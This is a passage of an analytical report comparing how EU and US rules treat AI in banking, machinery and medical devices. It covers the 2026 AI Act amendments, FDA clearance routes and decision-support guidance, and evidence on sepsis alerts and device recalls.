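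In May 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported that federal financial regulators oversaw AI mostly through existing laws, guidance and examinations. It found serious gaps at one regulator, the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, member-owned institutions that offer many of the same services as banks. The agency's guidance on models was limited in scope and detail, so the GAO recommended that it cover more kinds of model. The agency also had no authority to examine the technology companies that supply credit unions. The GAO repeated its 2015 request that Congress grant that authority.

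A credit union and a bank may therefore buy the same model from the same company, but only the bank's regulator can inspect the seller. Less than a year after the GAO found the guidance for credit unions too limited, the banking agencies replaced their own fuller guidance with the lighter 2026 version.

### How far "already regulated" holds

The claim is strongest for documents, logs and reports of computer failures. Banks already produce most of this material and their supervisors know how to read it, so asking to keep one set of records instead of two is reasonable. The claim is nearly as strong for cybersecurity in the EU, if banks add tests for attacks aimed at AI. In the United States, it also holds for explaining why credit was refused.

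The claim that banks and insurers are already regulated enough holds only partly for human oversight, since a right to ask for review doesn't help applicants who never suspect a mistake. Monitoring depends on what the bank looks for, and existing rules give it good reason to notice unexpected defaults but little reason to study the people it turned away.

The claim that banks and insurers are already regulated enough is weakest for biased data and unfair refusals. EU lawmakers were right not to let banks meet Article 10 of the AI Act by following existing financial rules. The same reasoning suggests that they should have allowed this for the monitoring duty only where banking law already makes banks measure the risk. In the United States, the OCC, which supervises national banks, stopped checking them for unintended discrimination in 2025, so they cannot cite its checks as evidence that they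 are already regulated on this point.

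## Why did machinery leave the EU AI Act in 2026 while medical devices stayed in?

Like the banks, machine builders and medical device makers argued that a law of their own already regulated them, but they sought a bigger change. Both asked lawmakers to move their product law from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex, which would end the Act's direct duties for their products. In July 2026 lawmakers moved machinery law to Section B and kept device law in Section A.

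### From the proposal to the law

The Commission started the process on 19 November 2025 by proposing a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It mainly wanted to delay the duties for high-risk systems, because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late and many countries hadn't yet set up the authorities to enforce them. The proposal didn't move any product law between the lists, and MedTech Europe read it as confirming that the Act should remain a general rule.

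Four weeks later, on 16 December, the Commission published a proposal from its health department, the European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), which mostly revises the two laws on medical devices and in vitro diagnostics. It would also put device law in Section B of the AI Act's first annex, a list of laws that the proposal's long title says it amends. That change would release devices from the Act's direct duties, which the Commission's earlier proposal had kept in place.

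On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Amendment 44 would have moved all the laws in Section A to Section B, according to *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* by IPN, a Portuguese innovation institute. The move would have covered toys, lifts and radio equipment as well as machinery and medical devices.

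The Council wanted device makers to keep complying with both laws. Negotiators failed to agree at a trilogue on 28 April, and MedTech Europe reported that the overlap between the AI Act and sector law was one of the main disputes. They met again on 6 May and early the next morning reached a deal under which machinery law would be the only one of the twelve laws in Section A to move.

In June the European Parliament approved the deal by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Support had fallen by 146 votes since March, though the totals don't show which part of the deal put members off. The deal became Regulation 2026/1744, which has been in force since 27 July 2026.

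### The case for leaving

VDMA, the machine builders' association, could point to the Machinery Regulation, which already dealt with AI. The Commission proposed it on the same day in April 2021 as the AI Act, and lawmakers adopted it in 2023. It applies from 20 January 2027. It has rules for machines whose behaviour changes through machine learning, which it calls "self-evolving". For example, if a robot arm uses a learned model to recognise people and slow down near them, an outside body must check the system, the arm must stay within its defined task and space, and the system must record data about its safety decisions, which must be kept for a year.

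In July 2025 the head of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced computer chips, was among dozens of European chief executives who asked for a two-year pause to the AI Act. Roland Busch of Siemens said he hadn't signed because the request didn't go far enough and he wanted the rules rewritten. The German government, led by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, then advocated for industrial AI in Brussels.

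MedTech Europe made its case jointly with DIGITALEUROPE and COCIR, which represents makers of medical imaging equipment, to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the ambassadors of the EU countries. The three groups argued that device law was already strict enough and that a second set of duties would slow patients' access to new technology.

One example in Olbrechts is a glucose monitor with built-in AI, which estimates a diabetic patient's blood sugar around the clock. If the estimate is wrong, the patient may inject the wrong dose of insulin, whether the fault lies in the sensor or the software. Comparing the monitor's readings with blood tests will reveal both kinds of fault. The example works well for errors that show up in an overall test, but it is less convincing for errors that affect a small group, because a monitor can be accurate on average and still do badly for, say,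 pregnant women if few of them were in the trial. Whether inspections under device law catch such errors depends on how closely the inspectors look at who took part.

Device makers also had a practical argument that machine builders mostly lacked. The current device laws took effect in 2021 and 2022 and were much stricter than the old ones. The European Commission concedes in its proposal that notified bodies had too little capacity and manufacturers were not ready, so important devices might have disappeared from the market. The EU extended the transition for older devices to the end of 2027 or the end of 2028, depending on the risk class. The AI duties for products start in August 2028, between those two dates, when notified bodies may be at their busiest. A shortage of inspectors supports a later deadline but not a permanent move to Section B.

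### The case for staying

The German Trade Union Confederation, the consumer federation BEUC, and doctors' and hospital federations opposed the move, mainly because they feared that the Act's duties would disappear before anything replaced them.

The unions had a stronger point about informing workers, but it got less attention. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, an employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. Lawmakers have ordered the Commission to copy many of the Act's duties into machinery law, but not this one, because machinery law regulates the companies that make and sell machines, not the factories that use them. A 1989 EU directive on safety at work still requires employers to consult workers about new technology that affects their health and safety, but it doesn't cover everything a worker might want to know about an AI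 system. Nobody checked whether the directive was equivalent before lawmakers dropped the duty for machinery.

The German testing companies known as TÜV also wanted all the product laws to stay in Section A. They earn fees from checking products, and several are notified bodies for medical devices, so each extra duty that needs an outside check is potential business for them. That is a reason to verify their claims. Anyone can check TÜV AI.Lab's claim that eleven of the twelve laws contained no AI-specific requirements by reading the laws. (The exception is almost certainly the Machinery Regulation.) Device makers have a financial interest too, so their claim that the Act adds nothing is also worth verifying.

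### The reasons lawmakers gave

In Recital 37 of the amending regulation, lawmakers wrote that the AI Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks by outsiders, and therefore complements the product laws "without duplicating them". This reasoning applies to every law in the Act's first annex, including machinery law, so it does little to explain why machinery was treated differently from medical devices.

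In the recitals, EU lawmakers wrote that applying the AI Act and machinery law together "might lead to overlaps". They concluded that machinery should move out of the AI Act because of "the specific nature of machinery and the machinery sector", but did not explain what that nature was.

The two recitals don't strictly contradict each other, because a law can be designed to complement another and still overlap with it in places. But the European Union's amending regulation has a separate remedy for overlap, the equivalence test, which removes one duty at a time and only where the product law protects people equally well. If overlap were the whole problem, lawmakers could have applied that test to machinery, as with the other eleven laws. They didn't require it for machinery, so the "specific nature" has to justify the difference.

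A good reason to remove machinery from the law would be a feature of machines that makes one of the Act's duties unsuitable. Some robots act too fast for a person to overrule them, as a car's emergency brake does. But this makes only one duty unsuitable, and only for some machines. Some medical devices have the same problem, such as implants that correct dangerous heart rhythms. Company size doesn't distinguish the two industries either, since both consist largely of small and medium-sized firms.

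The best candidate explanation is that machinery law already had rules for machine learning and medical device law did not, though Recital 42 leaves this out. The explanation is incomplete, because lawmakers wouldn't have ordered the Commission to add more rules if the existing ones had been enough.

### What machine builders have to do now

Now that machinery is in Section B, its AI duties must come from machinery law. The Commission has to adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to that law, and those requirements must reflect these parts of the AI Act:

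- the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15, such as suitable data, logs and human oversight
- quality management and the keeping of logs (Articles 17 and 19)
- monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73).

The level of protection must be "consistent with" the AI Act, and the new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Cars and aircraft, which have been in Section B since 2024, have no such deadline.

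The date matters because of concern about a gap between the two sets of rules. On paper there is none, because the AI Act's duties for products were also due to start on 2 August 2028. If the Commission meets its deadline, machine builders will face new requirements on the same day as lift makers and toy makers.

Duties for Section A products start on the set date even if the Commission hasn't finished its guidance, but machine builders have no new duties until the delegated act exists. Delay is quite likely. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and late standards were one of the main reasons for the amendment. The Commission also has to finish well before August 2028, because the Parliament or the Council may object to a delegated act before it takes effect, and companies need time to adapt.

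Machines would still be regulated if the delegated act came late. The Machinery Regulation's own rules on learning systems will have applied since January 2027, so an outside body would still check the robot arm, and the arm would still have to stay within its space. Mostly the rules on data would be missing. For example, nobody would have to show that the engineers had trained the arm's camera system on pictures of people in wheelchairs or of workers crouching.

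Lawmakers also sensibly provided that, until machinery has its own AI standards, a builder who follows the standards written for the AI Act will count as meeting the new machinery requirements. Many builders will probably do so, especially if they also sell products that remain in Section A. In that case, the move would change which authority they answer to more than how they design their machines.

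Penalties will also differ. A company that breaks the AI Act's high-risk duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or, for smaller firms, whichever is lower). Under the Machinery Regulation, each country sets its own penalties, so the penalty for a breach may be much lower in one country than in another.

### What device makers got instead

The new Article 2(13) of the Act gives makers of medical devices, lifts, toys and the other Section A products the equivalence test. The Commission may limit a duty where the product law protects health, safety "or" fundamental rights at least as well, provided that the Act's overall level of protection doesn't fall. Without that proviso, someone could use the word "or" to argue that a product law which protects health equally well may replace a duty that also protects people from discrimination.

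The test covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which are mostly duties of the company that makes the system. It doesn't cover Article 26, so hospitals keep their own duties when they use an AI device, such as assigning competent staff to oversee it. It also doesn't cover monitoring after sale or incident reporting, even though these are among the strongest parts of device law. The 2024 Act already had shortcuts for both. A device maker may build the AI monitoring into its existing system, and has to report separately only incidents that breach fundamental rights law.

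The regulation requires the Commission to set these limits in delegated acts by 2 August 2027. Some commentaries wrongly say these will be implementing acts, over which the Parliament has no veto. Either the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, or six if one of them extends the period. The Parliament voted to move all twelve laws, so it is unlikely to block generous limits, and the Council is the more likely obstacle.

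If the Commission uses all the time it has, the objection period could last until November 2027 or February 2028. Device makers would then learn which duties they can skip only six to nine months before the duties begin. A company designing a scanner today can't wait that long, so it will have to plan for all of them.

How much relief device makers can expect depends on how the two laws compare. The Commission hasn't published a comparison for this purpose yet, so the following is a rough estimate from the text of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation.

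| AI Act duty | Closest requirement in device law | Would it pass the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (9) | A risk management system for the life of the device | Probably, for health and safety |
| Suitable data (10) | Clinical evidence that the device works, but no rules on training data | Probably not |
| Technical documentation (11) | A detailed technical file | Probably, and the Act already accepts a single file |
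| Automatic logs (12) | No general duty | No |
| Information for users (13) | Instructions that cover performance, limits and risks | Probably |
| Human oversight (14) | Design that reduces user error, but no duty to let a person overrule the device | Only in part |
| Accuracy, robustness and security (15) | Reliable performance and protection against unauthorised access | Mostly, except for attacks aimed at AI |
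| Quality management (17) | A quality management system | Mostly |

If this is roughly accurate, device makers were right about half the list, and it is easy to see why they preferred a move to Section B. The test would exempt them from duties they already largely fulfil, which cost them the least, but keep the rules on data and logs, which may require new work.

Lawmakers wrote that the Commission "shall" adopt these delegated acts, which makes them mandatory. They seem to have assumed that it would find some duties to limit, and the table suggests that it will. But having to set limits by a fixed date also puts pressure on the Commission to ease duties in doubtful cases, such as human oversight.

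Device makers also got some help with the shortage of inspectors. If the product law allows it, a notified body can now submit one application and undergo one assessment for the extra designation it needs to check AI, instead of repeating the process for each law. The regulation's list of codes for the kinds of AI product a body may check begins at 0102, because 0101 would have belonged to machinery.

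### The narrower definition of "safety component"

All the Section A industries and the machine builders benefited from the new definition of a safety component. It leaves out AI that only improves performance or convenience, unless its failure would endanger someone. Whether a system has a safety function now depends on the purpose its provider gives it, and according to the preamble, AI doesn't have one merely because it is part of a regulated product. A new paragraph also excludes products that need an outside check only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

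The Act's definition of a safety component still matters for machinery after the move, because the Commission's new machinery requirements will apply only to AI that the Act classifies as high-risk. For example, a learned program might plan the quickest path for a robot arm. It is meant to save time, so its purpose doesn't make it a safety component. But it still counts as one if a bad path could send the arm into a worker, because its failure would then endanger health. A builder can avoid this by fitting a conventional light barrier that stops the arm whenever someone crosses it. The planner's failure would then arguably no longer endanger anyone, and the factory would be safer. This seems like a good incentive, provided that the authorities check whether the barrier works independently of the planner.

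Many device makers gain nothing from the narrower definition. Software that looks for tumours on scans is itself a medical device, so it can be high-risk without being a component of another product. The new definition mainly helps makers of equipment that contains AI, such as a scanner with a program that schedules its maintenance.

### The device makers' second attempt

On the morning of the deal, MedTech Europe said that the revision of the device laws was now the critical way to pursue its demands. The Commission had proposed that revision in December 2025, and the proposal already included the move to Section B.

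The proposal has other purposes. *Medical devices*, a briefing from the Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), reports that an evaluation found the current device laws had caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. Doctors, hospitals and manufacturers commonly make this complaint. The AI clause is a small part of a long text about certificates and notified bodies, so a member of Parliament could easily support the revision for reasons unrelated to AI.

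In September 2026, as EU health ministers met in Dublin, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warned that medical device makers were about to leave the AI Act as part of the device reform. In the headline of its statement, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), it asked whether ministers could call for AI tests and delete the AI rules at the same time. Pharmazeutische Zeitung, a journal for pharmacists, reported the warning in *TÜV-Verband warnt vor schwächeren KI-Vorgaben*.

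The Parliament's health committee approved the revision on 3 December 2026 and kept most of the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. TÜV-Verband said the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. This suggests that the committee kept the AI clause in some form, but a critic's press release is weak evidence for the exact wording, and the committee may have attached conditions. The Parliament still has to agree on a final text with the Council, which insisted in May on keeping devices under both laws.

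The revision would also let device makers avoid the equivalence test. Article 2(13) applies only to Section A, so once device law moved to Section B, the Commission would have no reason to compare the two laws duty by duty. Device makers would escape the duties that device law already matches and also the duty on training data, which it probably doesn't match. Patients would depend on what the Commission later wrote into device law.

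The revision of the device law matters even if lawmakers remove its AI clause. If it lets makers certify more of their software themselves, as TÜV-Verband fears, that software will no longer need an outside check and will leave the high-risk class, even if no law moves from one list to the other. It is also harder to argue that a device law with fewer independent checks protects people as well as the AI Act does. Device makers are therefore asking for more trust in their own law while the EU is loosening it. They could answer that the current checks are slow and expensive and don't prevent much harm, and the evaluation partly supports them on the costs.

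### Explaining the different outcomes

Machinery had the better case for leaving because its law already covered machine learning, which gave the Commission something to build on. That probably made the move easier to defend, but it doesn't fully explain why medical devices stayed in. Lawmakers could have given the Commission the same order and deadline for device law. They had that option in May, and the Parliament had voted for a move.

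Moving machinery out also removed less from the Act than moving medical devices would have. Most machines can be certified by their makers without an outside check, so their AI was never going to be high-risk by the product route. Most medical software that informs a diagnosis or treatment does need an outside check, so moving device law would have removed a large part of the AI in products that the Act treats as high-risk. For a negotiator who wanted to protect the general rule, machinery was the smaller concession. The preamble doesn't give this reason, but it fits what the Council did.

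MedTech Europe blamed politics, saying that industrial AI got an exemption after "sustained pressure from Germany" while medical devices didn't get one. The lobby gave no details of the pressure, and it has an obvious reason to prefer this explanation to the possibility that its arguments were weaker. But the pressure was public, and Germany is the EU's largest economy and the home of VDMA, so German pressure explains fairly well why machinery succeeded. It doesn't explain why devices failed, because it is harder to see why Germany would have pushed for only one of the two industries. The country also has many device makers, and Siemens both makes factory equipment and owns a large stake in the device maker Siemens Healthineers.

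Device makers also faced opposition from doctors and hospitals, whose objections were hard to dismiss because they buy the devices and know what goes wrong with them. Machine builders sell to factory owners, who had little reason to object to cheaper compliance. Workers did object, but they don't buy the machines. The medical opposition may have strengthened the Council's resistance, but it evidently didn't persuade most members of the Parliament, who voted for the device makers' position in March.

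The pending revision probably best explains why medical devices stayed in. Negotiators disagreed about devices in May but didn't have to settle the question then, because another proposal on it was already before them. The Council could refuse the device makers without ruling out a later change, and the Parliament could accept the refusal without giving up its position. Machinery had no second proposal pending, so the omnibus was the only chance VDMA and its allies would have for some time.

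On this reading, the negotiators compromised between a Parliament that wanted to move twelve laws and a Council that resisted. German support and the existing rules on machine learning made machinery the natural choice for the one law to move. The negotiators didn't have to decide that machines differ from medical devices in a way that matters for AI, which may be why the preamble contains no explanation of how they differ. The outcome alone doesn't show whether an industry got its way for good or bad reasons.

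The device revision will test this explanation. If the Council accepts the move there, the difference between the two industries was largely a matter of timing. If it refuses again, it will have to give a reason, because there is no other proposal to which it could postpone the question. A third possibility is to copy the machinery solution, moving device law but requiring the Commission to add matching requirements by a fixed date. That date matters more for patients than which list device law is on, because without it the new requirements for medical AI could be delayed indefinitely, as they are for AI in cars.

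## How has American health regulation treated medical AI?

European device makers wanted medical device law to be the only law governing their AI. American device makers already have that arrangement, so the record of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives some indication of how well device law works for AI, although European and American device law differ in many details.

### How software becomes a medical device

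Under the American device statute, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, whatever technology it uses. A wristband that measures heart rate for fitness isn't a device, but the same wristband is one if the company sells it to detect heart problems. Companies can therefore sometimes avoid device law by limiting what they claim a product does. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that gives users wellness advice, and said the feature needed no submission to the FDA, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

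Most AI devices reach the market by a route called 510(k), after a section of the statute. The maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not make the new one less safe or effective. Stricter routes exist for high-risk devices and for new kinds of device that have no predicate, but 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices on the market by the end of 2025 had come through 510(k), according to *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

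A company with a new program for spotting lung nodules can typically test it on stored scans with known diagnoses and compare the results with those of an older program. This is quick, and it makes sense when the programs differ only slightly. But the older program may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older one. Regulators can therefore clear a modern neural network through a chain of comparisons that began with software that worked quite differently, without anyone having tested either program on new patients.

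This system made AI hard to update, because a significant change to a device normally needs a new submission, and developers want to retrain their models often. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan, along with the device. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance, the plan lists the intended changes, sets out how the company will test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA still checks the changes, but it does so when it reviews the plan. For example, the maker of the nodule program might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner, and promise to release the new version only if it misses no more nodules than the old one on a fixed set of test scans. If the company wanted the program to look for broken ribs as well, it would need a new submission.

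In October 2025, a petition on behalf of Harrison.ai, a company that makes radiology AI, asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review if the manufacturer already had a clearance for a similar product. The company argued in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that regulation was keeping more comprehensive software from American doctors, and it offered monitoring after sale, transparency and training in place of new submissions. The Radiological Society of North America objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small modifications.

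On 1 April 2026, the FDA refused a request for a 510(k) exemption for radiology AI devices. It was worried about false results and variable performance, and doubted that monitoring after sale would catch enough problems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. In its refusal letter, quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA also pointed out that one clearance doesn't show that a manufacturer is good at developing the next device. The same objection applies to most entity-level exemptions.

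### The 2016 exemption for decision support

Congress had already created a larger exemption, which covered some clinical decision support software. This software helps doctors and nurses make decisions about patients, for example by warning that two drugs interact badly. In October 2013 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican member of the House, introduced a bill to limit the FDA's authority over health software. She argued that the agency should focus on the products that pose the greatest risk to patients, as Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act Seen as Status Quo for CDS Software* reported. A version of her idea became section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act, which President Obama signed on 13 December 2016.

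The software industry had sought the exemption for about three years, and its lobbyists were "delighted", according to Citeline's *'Cures' Bill Circumvents FDA On Medical Software Regs*. In Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software*, Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer for makers of decision support software, made the industry's argument that such programs support a doctor's judgment and don't replace it. On this view, a doctor who can see and check the information behind a recommendation is the safeguard. But HIMSS, a large health technology society, worried about how the bill defined decision support.

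Section 3060 also took some simpler software out of device law, such as programs for billing and appointments, as Shapiro and Newberger (2017), in *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation*, explain. Decision support software is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
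2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The exemption depends on how the software is used, and its fourth condition reflects its purpose. Congress also let the government bring a type of software back under device law if it would probably cause serious harm, and required the FDA to report on the effects, as it did in *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024). Few of the exemptions industries have sought in Europe came with so many safeguards.

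The weak point is that a doctor may not be able to review the basis of a recommendation. Evans and Ossorio (2018), in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, asked whether software can provide explanations that a doctor would understand. A program that applies a published guideline can display it, but a neural network trained on 100,000 patient records has no comparable text to display. A list of the factors that most affected the network's answer may be only a rough account of how it reached that answer.

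### The 2022 and 2026 guidance

The statute left room for interpretation, and in its 2022 guidance the FDA read the exemption narrowly. Under the third condition, software could offer a doctor a list of options but not a single specific answer, and a risk score for a particular disease counted as a specific answer. The FDA also excluded software that supports urgent decisions. Critics, including the senator who chaired the Senate's health committee in early 2026, argued that the agency had added conditions not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

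Critics had a reasonable objection to how the FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gives a single recommendation. Under the guidance, a program that recommended the one suitable antibiotic was a medical device, while a program that listed the same antibiotic above two poor alternatives might not be. This gave developers a reason to make their software less clear.

The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026), dates from 29 January and makes only a small correction to the 6 January version.

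The main change is that the FDA will not enforce device law against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The software is still legally a device, so a later commissioner could reverse the policy without asking Congress. In one pair of FDA examples, the policy covers a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking and blood pressure, but not one that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours.

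The FDA also dropped urgency from its reading of the third condition. Some readers concluded that software for emergencies was now exempt. *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, says they were wrong, because several examples in the new text still treat such software as a device. Urgency now counts mainly under the fourth condition, since a professional who has no time can't independently review anything. This gives it a stronger legal basis, because it follows from the statute's wording. The FDA adds that people under time pressure are more likely to follow a machine's suggestion without thinking.

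### A hospital sepsis alert

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within hours. Prompt antibiotics reduce deaths, so many hospitals run software that watches patients' records and alerts a nurse when the risk looks high. This is how such an alert fares under the four conditions:

| Condition | Does the sepsis alert meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Yes, if it uses laboratory results and occasional temperature or blood pressure readings. No, if it analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings, which the FDA treats as a pattern. |
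| 2. Medical information | Yes, for the same results and readings |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | No, because the FDA considers an alarm for a particular illness a specific diagnostic output |
| 4. Independent review | No, because the nurse has to act too quickly to check the reasoning |

The alert is therefore a device, and the FDA's guidance lists sepsis alerts as an example. A program that only showed a doctor the hospital's infection guideline next to the patient's latest results would be much more likely to be exempt.

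Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, included a sepsis model in its software, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on although the FDA had never cleared it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those patients had sepsis, so about seven in eight alerts were false. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. Its main benefit was flagging 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

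Researchers often measure the performance of such models by the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the illness gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies with 922,754 patients and got 0.65.

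Epic has since replaced the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found scores of 0.82 to 0.92, a large improvement. The researchers still reported many false alerts and big differences between hospitals, and advised each hospital to test the model on its own patients.

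The sepsis case supports the FDA's view that such alerts need review, because doctors could not tell from the score that the first model was poor. But a 510(k) review might not have caught the problem, since the company had its own test results from three sites and a reviewer might have accepted them. The differences between hospitals suggest that testing by the buyer matters as much as approval before sale, but American device law mostly regulates the seller.

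### How many cleared devices had clinical tests?

Several research teams have gone through the FDA's public list of AI devices and the summaries that companies publish with their clearances. Their counts differ because they cover different periods and define testing differently, but they agree that strong evidence is rare:

- *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 691 devices cleared up to 2023. The summaries gave some details of a study for 53% of them, and only six reported a randomised trial. For 4.5% they described the people in the test data, and for 8.7% they reported an assessment of bias.
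- *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (2025) looked at 717 radiology devices. Companies had tested 5% of them prospectively, meaning on patients who came in after the study began. In 8% of cases the tests included a person using the software.
- Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, give their main result in the title.

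Device makers can fairly object to some of this. The FDA sees more than the public summary, so a detail missing from the summary doesn't prove that a test wasn't done. Few products of any kind go through a randomised trial before a 510(k) clearance. Stored scans are also a reasonable way to measure whether a program finds nodules, but they reveal little about what happens when a tired radiologist uses it at the end of a shift. For that reason, the 8% figure is more worrying than the small number of trials.

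### Recalls

Recalls are one sign of whether untested devices cause trouble. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some several times, for 182 recalls in all. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these. Some 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. After adjustment for type of company, year and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for those with it.

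Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices cleared up to August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them, half of these within about 15 months. The raw figures look similar to those of Lee and colleagues:

| Group of devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
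| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information about a study | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software alone | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

The last two rows complicate this finding. A scanner with built-in AI can fail because of a loose cable, which no clinical study of the software would prevent. When Ren and colleagues accounted for hardware and other features, the link between missing studies and recalls became much weaker. Devices with no information about a study had an estimated 1.39 times the recall rate of those with one, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so the true effect could be zero. They still describe the risk as higher because they used a lower threshold, an 80% probability of some increase. For a typical device without reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one.

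The evidence that skipping clinical tests leads to recalls is suggestive but not firm. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A hospital will complain about a program that crashes, but it may not notice for years that a program misses more tumours in one ethnic group, since a missed tumour looks the same as a healthy scan until the patient falls ill. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out faults that companies fixed with a software update and never labelled as a recall.

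American device law requires companies to fix faults once they are discovered, and the recall figures show that this part works, though 59% of the recalls in the 2025 study were still unresolved when it ended. Device law is much weaker at discovering faults that depend on who the patients are. The AI Act's requirement for suitable data addresses that problem directly, and European device law probably doesn't match that requirement either. American evidence can't settle the European dispute over whether device law already covers the risks of AI, but it gives device makers little support on faults of this kind.

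### Chatbots and hospitals' own models

By September 2026 the FDA's list had grown to 1,614 AI devices, none of which used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Patients and doctors still use generative AI. Commercial chatbots that don't claim a medical purpose are outside the FDA's authority, and a lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative tools in medicine are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to paperwork.

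In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how to review generative devices. It suggested testing their competence somewhat as examiners test doctors, because nobody can check every answer a chatbot might give. It also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Four months earlier, it had told Harrison.ai that such monitoring had serious limits. The two positions are compatible if the FDA believes monitoring can improve, but it will have to show how. Meanwhile, a pilot scheme lets some companies, including one whose AI voice agent delivers therapy by phone, collect data from real patients without FDA authorisation.

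According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argues that Congress should write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He thinks this AI should be regulated, but not as a commercial device. The sepsis studies give his proposal some support. A hospital that builds a model for its own patients can test it on them, and it can't blame an outside developer if the model fails. The risk is that a famous hospital's reputation would be accepted in place of testing.

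### Rules that the professions wanted

American states license doctors and therapists, while the FDA regulates products. Professions that want rules on AI therefore often go to state legislatures, where they have asked for more regulation, usually of others outside their profession.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has applied since January 2025. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored it. Health insurers may use AI when they decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, but the AI must consider the individual patient's history and not only data about groups. Only a doctor or another qualified, licensed professional, not AI, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Regulators may inspect the software.

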